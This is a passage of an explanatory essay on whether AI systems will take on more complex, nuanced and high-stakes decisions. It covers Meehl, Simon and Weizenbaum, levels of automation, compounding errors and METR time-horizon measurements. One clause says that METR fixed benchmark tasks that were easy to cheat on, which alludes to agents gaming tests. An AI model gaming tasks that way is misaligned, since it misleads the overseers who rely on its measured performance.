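# Will AI Take On More Complex and Nuanced Decisions as It Improves?

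## What the claim says and where it comes from

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as which loan to approve, which benefit claim to investigate or when a car should brake. Many people expect that as artificial intelligence (AI) improves, it will make decisions that are more complex, less clear-cut and more consequential than the ones it makes today.

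Two medical decisions show the range the forecast covers. A doctor renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets checks a recent reading, the kidney tests, the patient's other drugs and any side effects. If nothing has changed, the doctor renews it, and nearly every competent doctor would do the same. The doctor can usually correct a mistake at the next appointment. A doctor deciding whether to stop a dying patient's treatment has to weigh an uncertain prognosis, what the patient once said about such a situation, what the family now reports, and what another few weeks would be worth to someone in that condition. Two good doctors can read the same chart and disagree. No later test will show which of them was right, and the choice can't be reversed once the patient has died.

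A decision is delegated when a system's choice among options takes effect without a person approving it first, even if someone could reverse it later. In a pilot in Utah, for example, software renews prescriptions and the pharmacy dispenses the tablets, so the decision is delegated. If the software only drafted the renewal for a doctor to sign, the decision would not be delegated, though the difference would be small if the doctor signed everything without reading it.

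Decisions differ in complexity, nuance and stakes. Complexity is the number of steps, facts and interacting considerations in a decision. Nuance is how much the decision depends on context, values or tacit knowledge (what people know how to do but cannot fully put into rules), so that competent people may disagree and there is no agreed answer to check it against. Stakes are how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be, including whether anyone could undo them.

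A decision can be complex, nuanced or high-stakes without being all three. Rostering an airline's crews involves thousands of interacting constraints but very little nuance, because anyone can check whether a roster breaks a rule and what it costs. Deciding whether a joke in a school newspaper is cruel requires three facts at most, but reasonable teachers will disagree about it. An implantable defibrillator makes a narrow decision about heart rhythm with a life at stake. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, groups it with airbags and anti-lock brakes, devices that must act too fast for a person to step in. Trading algorithms have lost billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman points out that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage, so the stakes are lower than if the losses were permanent. Even the deathbed decision need not be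 complex, since it sometimes depends on a single fact, such as whether the patient meant what she said.

Progress on increasingly complex problems does not show that a system can handle nuanced ones. Much of the disagreement about the forecast is over whether such progress is a reason to expect that it can.

### Three claims in one forecast

People who argue about the forecast often defend one part of it while their opponents attack another. It helps to take it apart.

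The capability claim is that improving systems will be able to make more complex and nuanced decisions at least some of the time. This is the easiest part to support, since one good decision on a hard case shows that it is possible. Better evidence would be several generations of models, each handling cases the previous one could not, with experienced practitioners rating the decisions as highly as a colleague's in blind reviews. Scores that kept rising on problems a program can grade but stalled on problems only human judges can assess would count against the claim.

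The reliability claim is that AI systems will make such decisions correctly often enough, and fail predictably and mildly enough, for the stakes. One success is almost no evidence of this. The claim is supported if the error rate across repeated runs and unfamiliar cases falls to the level the stakes require, and the remaining errors occur where the system signals uncertainty. Erratic, silent or severe failures count against it, even when a rising average hides them. Early results can also mislead. Shneiderman recounts how Google Flu Trends, which Google built to predict outbreaks, succeeded at first but then declined until Google withdrew the website. Its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and the wider setting.

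The reliability claim is hard to state for nuanced decisions because "correctly" has no clear meaning when competent people disagree. Researchers have to use substitutes, none of which is equivalent to correctness: how often the system agrees with a panel of experts, whether it gives the same outcome when the same case is repeated, and whether it passes cases that divide the experts to a human (escalation).

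The delegation claim is that people and institutions will actually hand such decisions over to AI. It would gain support if hospitals, courts and firms let a system's output take effect in more nuanced and higher-stakes matters, and especially if they kept doing so after the first serious errors. Evidence against it would include systems that remain advisers for years despite good records, and laws that keep them in that role. For example, the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Expert forecasts about how much control people will keep over decisions are mainly relevant to this claim.

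The forecast requires all three claims to be true, but institutions can delegate decisions even if the other two claims are false. Australia's welfare agency, for example, automated the detection and collection of debts in a scheme known as Robodebt, and wrongly pursued many people for money. A growing number of delegated decisions is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the systems make them well.

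### Meehl, Simon and Weizenbaum

The argument is decades older than today's AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, published in 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert who combines facts about a person in his head makes better predictions than a formula that combines them by fixed arithmetic. The prediction might be, for instance, whether a treatment will work.

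Meehl had reasons to hope so. He practised as a psychotherapist, and soon after the book he wrote that theory and introspection about his own work had led him to credit clinicians with certain unique powers. The evidence, about twenty comparisons of clinicians with formulas by 1954, was less favourable to clinicians. In one comparison, of psychiatric patients undergoing shock therapy, the formula predicted outcomes markedly better than the psychiatric staff did, even though its inputs were the same sort of vague, impressionistic ratings that psychiatrists made in their daily work. The formula was better at combining the useful information that human observers supplied.

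Later research mostly supported Meehl's conclusion. In his preface to the 1996 edition, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies across many fields found the clinician more accurate. The remaining studies included ties as well as wins for the formula. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, reviewed Meehl's arguments half a century later and judged that his conclusion had held up.

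This strong result is a reason to doubt that expert judgement must beat calculation whenever a case looks delicate. But it concerns predictions, which can later be checked against what happened. It does not help anyone decide whether to continue a treatment that will probably extend life by three weeks. Developers of modern language models also cannot assume that Meehl's evidence applies to their systems, because his formulas always return the same answer for the same numbers and language models often do not.

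Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, went much further. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) divided decisions into programmed and nonprogrammed ones and expected computers to handle both. *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, gives the standard form of the distinction, in which programmed decisions recur, so an organisation can develop rules for them, while nonprogrammed decisions are novel and require thought and attention. The chapter adds that a programmed decision may be fairly complex, so Simon's distinction does not separate easy decisions from hard ones. It also does not quite separate nuanced decisions from straightforward ones, since a parole board sees the same kind of case every week and still has no rule that settles it.

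Simon's optimism predates the book. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) looks back on a 1957 speech in which Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. They said that in "a visible future" the problems such machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". They expected dramatic advances within about ten years, but the best known of these, a computer becoming world chess champion, took forty years.

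By 1966 people close to the work had noticed the delay. A chapter in *The Impact of Computers on Management* described a plateau, pointing out that its predictions looked much like ones made more than eight years earlier. It still predicted that "in a few years a heuristic spurt will follow", meaning progress in programs that search for solutions by rules of thumb. Simon's most quoted line, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", has an uncertain date. *This week in The History of AI* places it in the 1960 book, and other accounts place it in 1965, perhaps because an edition titled *The Shape of Automation* came out that year, according to the library record for Simon's 1977 revised edition. On either date, the twenty years ended decades ago.

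These missed deadlines are a stronger reason to distrust timetables than to distrust the direction, since computers eventually did several of the things Simon and Newell had promised. Their reasoning had a more interesting weakness. They extrapolated to everything a human mind does from early successes such as a program that proved theorems in logic, where a proof is either valid or not. People who expect AI's present progress to carry over to nuanced decisions reason similarly, though from far more capable machines. Simon also had doubters in his own field. Mintzberg (1977), in *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*, began to question Simon's view of intuition, the part of a manager's judgement that is hardest to write down as a procedure.

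Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a different kind of objection. He created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was alarmed that users believed it was intelligent. His objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) applies even to competent computers. In a passage that Berry (2024) reproduces in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his underlying distinction between deciding, a computation that can eventually be programmed, and choosing, the product of judgement, which includes emotion and other things outside mathematics.

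Weizenbaum combines two arguments in this passage. The first is that nobody now has a way of making computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". An advance in AI could in principle meet that objection. The second is that a computer's grounds for a decision are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, which no improvement would change. This second argument needs a further premise, that the worth of a decision depends on how the decider reached it as well as on how it turns out. That premise is plausible for a prison sentence or a decision at a deathbed, but hard to believe for a blood-pressure prescription. Neither argument implies that people will refrain from giving computers such decisions. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's fear that people would increasingly turn social and political problems over to computers, so his prediction was closer to Simon's than their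 quarrel suggests.

### Levels of automation

"Handing over" a decision can mean many things. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out ten levels of automation, adapted from a 1978 list by Sheridan and William Verplank. The right-hand column below applies each level to the blood-pressure prescription.

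| Level | What the computer does | With the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor reads the chart and decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Software lists every suitable drug and dose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three that fit this patient |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends renewing the current dose |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the renewal once the doctor clicks |
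| 6 | Allows a person limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the renewal at noon unless the doctor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | It sends the renewal and notifies the doctor |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | The doctor learns of the renewal by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if the computer so decides | It notifies the doctor only of renewals that it selects |
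| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person | It renews with no notice and no way to intervene |

Delegated decisions begin at level 6, where the output takes effect unless somebody stops it. At level 5 a person formally makes the decision, but automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should have checked it, can make level 5 work much like level 7.

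The same three researchers also divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can have a lot of autonomy at one stage and little at another. For example, software might analyse every chest scan in a hospital without supervision but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

Shneiderman objects to using a single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He argues that a good design can offer plenty of both, as surgical robots do when they let surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places. He contrasts these with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that an automated flight-control system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously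 than anyone expected.

The objection is a good one against using the scale to argue that every system should become more automated. It is weaker against using the scale to record who acts and who is told, provided one also asks whether a person can see what the system is doing and stop it. Shneiderman also points out that designers can raise the level of automation without a cleverer machine by standardising the setting, as they did with lift shafts. This matters for the forecast because an institution that rewrites a subtle decision as a checklist and then automates the checklist has delegated more, even though the computer handles no more nuance than before.

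### From language model to agent

Most of the systems now in dispute start as language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Further training then rewards useful answers. By itself, the model only produces text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. To turn a model into an agent, a developer places it inside a fairly ordinary program that gives it the goal and a list of tools. The model names a tool and writes an instruction for it, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit. An agent for prescriptions might look up the last blood-pressure reading, then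 the kidney tests, then the patient's other drugs, and then send the renewal. A setting in the surrounding program determines whether it pauses to ask a doctor before sending the renewal, so the same model can work at level 5 in one clinic and level 7 in another.

"Improves" covers several changes that usually happen together. Developers train a new generation of models with more computing power and better data. They also train the models by trial and error on checkable tasks, which a program or a person can quickly and cheaply mark right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. They let the models reason at greater length before answering, and they write better software around them. Outsiders mostly see the effect in test results, as a higher score on a fixed set of problems or a longer time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled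 human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Both measures track complexity much more closely than nuance, because a test needs answers that somebody can mark. They barely reflect stakes, since most tests deduct one point for a wrong answer about a drug whether the mistake would give a patient a rash or kill them.

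## Theory: how errors add up, and how reliable is reliable enough

A decision that takes a hundred steps can go wrong at any of them. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. If p is 99 percent and n is 100, that is about 37 percent. A system could therefore score 99 percent on one-step questions and still fail nearly two thirds of the time on a task that requires a hundred such steps.

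Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive large language model, or LLM, writes its output one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before.) Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same place and draw nearly the opposite lesson. They fix the success rate s that someone requires for the whole task and solve for the number of steps, H:

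H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693. On a test of single steps, that tenfold improvement would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point, and people watching the scores might conclude that progress had stalled.

The two lessons are consistent because they come from the same equation. Pessimists calculate how a given system's odds of success fall as the task gets longer, while Sinha and colleagues calculate how much longer a task can get as the system improves, if the odds of success stay the same. That length depends heavily on the odds required. A system that gets 99.9 percent of steps right can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time, but if it must succeed 99 percent of the time, the task can be only about ten steps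 long.

### Errors that breed and errors that get repaired

Real systems do not have a constant error rate per step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

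To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length itself, but seeing their own mistakes still led them to make more. "Thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

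In a separate test, the models had to do all the additions in one turn. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If the errors were independent, those figures would mean about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. No ordinary exam would pick up that difference.

Both the pessimistic and the optimistic calculation assume that one error makes the whole task fail, which isn't true if a system can recover. If a system makes errors on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten before they matter, it completes a hundred-step task about 90 percent of the time instead of 37. Self-conditioning works against recovery, because an error left in the record makes further errors more likely. The formula pⁿ also assumes that steps fail independently. If a shared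 fault makes several steps fail together, then at the same error rate per step, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs finish without errors than pⁿ predicts. Sinha and colleagues counted every error as a failure, so their scores don't account for errors a system could have repaired.

Whether an agent can repair an error depends on the task. If it looks up the wrong patient's kidney tests, the results may show a date of birth that doesn't match, and it can try again. But if it misjudges what a dying patient's family meant, it gets no such signal, and it can't correct the mistake after the patient has died. The pⁿ calculation is therefore probably more accurate for nuanced, irreversible decisions than for a coding task of the same length.

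### Ord's half-life model

It is hard to say how many steps real work contains. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes instead. His data came from METR, a nonprofit that runs AI models on software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call such a chance a hazard rate. Radioactive isotopes have a constant one, which is why half of a sample decays in a fixed time, and on Ord's proposal an agent likewise has a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon, T50. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

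S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate p as T50 multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). The table applies it to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns give the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching it, assuming all horizons double at the same pace.

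| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 h 9 min | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 h 26 min | 1.6 years | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 min | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

Ord used METR's first estimate of the doubling time, which was seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, and at that pace each further "nine" of reliability takes about 13 more months. On this model, high reliability arrives a few years late, and whether that is soon enough depends on the decision.

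METR's data suggest that the half-life model overestimates 80% horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind Ord's analysis, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a half-life implies about three times. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 1 hour 33 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had an estimated 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, while the half-life model predicts at least 5 hours 9 minutes.

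These estimates are rough. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon starts at 1 hour 49 minutes. Even with that value, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, still above METR's figure. For Mythos, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At 8.5 hours the model predicts an 80% horizon of 2 hours 44 minutes, slightly below METR's figure, so Mythos alone would not refute Ord. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would narrow the gap between the predicted and measured 80% horizons for Opus 4.5, but would not come close to closing it.

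METR reads both horizons in each pair off a single S-shaped curve fitted to a model's results, so they are not separate measurements. The curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), where T50 is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Drawing this curve through the two published points for Opus 4.5 and extending it to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while the half-life model gives about four minutes. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few tasks for a confident figure even at 95 percent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to alarm over METR's graph, arguing that a 50 percent bar does not address reliable performance at all.

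### Other failure curves

Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. In *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in failure analysis. Its extra parameter, k, lets the hazard rate rise during a task (k above 1) or fall (k below 1). Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

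A falling hazard rate improves an agent's chances on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach. For a given 50% horizon, it means more failures on short tasks than a constant rate does, and an agent would have to reach 99% on short tasks first. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by 3.4 years, instead of two years under a constant rate. But Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's curve, since each fit better for seven models. Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's does, and he calls the horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

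It is also doubtful that the data show a falling hazard rate within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, 27 percent of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those that survive, 20 percent fail in the second hour and 14 percent in the third. The overall failure rate falls, although it stays constant on each task, because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly attempts at the easier ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

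Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve could have been produced by a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazard rates, or by tasks whose hazard rates fall or rise during the task. Opus 4.5 and Mythos both meet that condition, with ratios of about 0.09 and 0.19. The wide gaps between their horizons count against a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still have its own.

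Repeated runs of the same task can in principle separate these cases, because they show how much of the failure is due to the task. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall within a task. For the five most capable models in an older release of the data, the results suggested that they rise. That second result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and it disappears in the newer release when Zhao uses only the tasks METR timed people on. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. I would put more weight on the negative result, which rests on well-established statistics, than on the suggestion of rising hazards.

 

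The dispute matters for deciding what to delegate. If tasks differ widely in difficulty, an agent may be almost always right on some and almost always wrong on others, and an institution that can tell them apart can delegate the easy ones long before the agent's average success rate looks safe. If the hazard rate rises within each task, it is better to keep tasks short and check the work between them.

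The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, which affects all of these curves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The pace in the table is therefore more reliable than the horizon lengths.

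### When handing a decision over pays

How reliable a system needs to be depends on what its errors cost. Suppose a person makes a decision with error rate e₁, a machine makes it with error rate e₂, each error costs C, and using the machine saves an amount s per decision. Handing over pays when the added errors cost less than the saving:

(e₂ − e₁) × C < s

The machine is therefore worth using as long as its error rate exceeds the person's by no more than s/C. If it saves $50 per decision and an error costs $1,000, it can be wrong up to 5 percentage points more often than the person. If an error costs $1 million, it can make only one extra error in 20,000 decisions. If it makes fewer errors than the person, it is worth using even when it saves nothing.

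The threshold becomes very strict for long decisions. If a decision takes a hundred independent steps, mistakes cannot be corrected, and a person would make none, the machine can err on at most about one step in 1,950 in the $1,000 case and one in two million in the $1 million case.

By the same arithmetic, keeping a person in the loop is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose the machine saves $50 per decision but adds 10 percentage points of error at $1,000 per error, an expected loss of $100. A reviewer who costs $20 per decision and catches 80 percent of the added errors cuts the loss to $20 and reduces the saving to $30, leaving a net gain of $10. The combination loses money if the reviewer catches fewer than 70 percent, which is a real risk where there is automation bias.

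Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's business school, arrived at a similar scheme from 25 years of building prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports. His *Harvard Business Review* article *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) sorts decisions by cost per error and by predictability, which is how much better than random today's best systems should perform. The newsletter Acronym describes a later version, the "trust heatmap" in his book *Thinking with Machines*, which weighs the probability of an error against its cost.

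Dhar's two dimensions are useful for a first sorting, but comparing a system with chance can mislead. The threshold should depend on how the system compares with whoever decides now. Where experts predict poorly, as Meehl found they often did, a system only modestly better than chance may still be an improvement.

The threshold treats errors as separate events with a known average harm, but one fault in a widely used system can repeat across thousands of cases before anybody notices, as happened with Robodebt. It also requires a value for the harm from each error. An insurer can estimate the loss from a wrongly paid claim, but there is no agreed value for the harm of stopping a patient's treatment too early. Where experts disagree about which choice was the error, e₁ and e₂ have no agreed values either.

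### How much testing it takes to show reliability

Showing that errors are rare takes a lot of testing, even when each error is easy to recognise. A system that fails once in 1,000 decisions has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure, and that chance drops to 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. A clean run of 3,000 therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. For the $1 million decision, with its limit of one extra error in 20,000, that means about 60,000 trials even if the person's own error rate is zero.

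Good systems will often fail such a test. A system that errs once in 2,000 decisions, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of making 3,000 without an error. A single error raises the number of test decisions needed to about 4,700.

The rule also explains why nobody can read a 99% horizon off METR's data. METR's suite has 228 tasks, so a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.3%. Metavert reports that five tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Success on all five would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the rival curves apart at very low failure rates.

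Driving is an extreme case of the problem because human drivers already cause so few deaths per mile. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, put the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in its 2016 analysis. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show a death rate that low with 95 percent confidence. In RAND's report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the required mileage, so test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

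More common harms are far easier to test for. Later RAND testimony gives a rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles, and by the same rule a system could show a lower rate with fewer than four million injury-free miles. An institution can therefore learn a lot about a system's frequent, minor errors in a trial period, but almost nothing about its rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the system stays the same, which it doesn't if the developer replaces the model every few months.

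### Why judgement may improve more slowly

As models improve, their error rate may fall faster for some decisions than for others because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. It takes an enormous number of grades, so they have to be easy to produce, quick and mostly right. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A decision to stop a patient's treatment is even harder to train for, since no later result can be used to grade it.

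If so, progress on checkable tasks will overstate progress on judgement, and most published trends will not reveal the gap, because benchmarks also rely on gradable tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own warning that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that people in real workplaces may not agree on whether a finished task was done well. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback loops.

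This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the argument is about how fast models improve and most of the evidence measures only how good they are at a given time. METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at judgement tasks than at coding, but that could be true even if they were improving equally fast at both.

Those who expect progress to carry over have two replies. The first is that skills learned on gradable problems generalise. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues offers some support, because general training in reasoning removed self-conditioning on a word-adding task that the researchers had devised themselves. Kwa and colleagues also saw newer models adapt to their mistakes instead of repeating them. Habits like these would help with almost any long decision. But both observations come from tasks with right answers, so they show reliability spreading from one checkable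 task to another, not whether it spreads to decisions that require judgement.

The other reply is that developers can create the missing grades. A panel of doctors might write a rubric for conversations about ending treatment, with items such as whether the answer includes a question about what the patient wanted and a statement that the prognosis is uncertain. A second model then grades thousands of attempts an hour against the rubric. This gets around the shortage of graders and could plausibly teach a model to avoid the mistakes that every competent doctor would recognise.

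But it works only as well as the grader does. In the same METR update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A grader with that weakness would reward some bad reasoning and penalise some good reasoning. Even a better grader would still be applying the panel's rubric. If half the profession would have written a different one, a rising score shows that the model's decisions are getting closer to this panel's, which the other half may not consider an improvement.

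## Benchmark trends and the gap on tasks of judgement

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI systems are taking on more complex work. METR devised the measure because most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, quickly stop being useful. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that a good model and an excellent one can both score 100 percent. A benchmark therefore separates models only during the short period when their scores fall in the middle. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, and nobody can say how 40 percent on the new one compares with 90 percent on the old one. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts easy and hard ones on the same scale.

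### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. Its original set combined three collections, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the two extremes. One is a collection of 66 single-step tasks that take software developers 1 to 30 seconds. The other is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third collection, HCAST, consists largely of software tasks. METR records how long skilled people take on the tasks, and uses an estimate where it has no recorded time.

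An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results and reads the 50% and 80% horizons off it. Both horizons describe the length of the task, not how long the agent runs, since an agent may finish a five-hour task in far less than five hours.

METR's first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length. Raising the odds from even to four to one, an 80% success rate, therefore requires halving the task length about 3.4 times. The 50% horizon was a record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the 80% horizon was about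 the same as that of older models.

### How far the trend depends on the tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, corrected tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and tested some of the same models again (METR, 2026). The table gives the 50% horizons of five models on both suites, before a further correction that METR made in March.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | 95% interval, revised suite |
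|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent on METR's new set of tasks, although the model had not changed. METR also switched the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounted for little of the difference. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

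These revisions affect projected dates much more than the direction of progress. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 54-fold on the original suite and 91-fold on the revised one. No plausible choice of software tasks would show stagnation, so the capability claim is well supported for complexity in software.

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement behind such results as "extremely noisy."

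Even so, the result surprised people who follow the trend closely. In January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. By March she judged that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite had almost run out of tasks that the model could not do. Responding to alarm over later models, Marcus argues that the same suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at an 80 percent success rate. People deciding what to delegate will find progress at that level more useful to know.

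### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to AI research and development (R&D). METR needed harder tasks, so the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. Time horizons still doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

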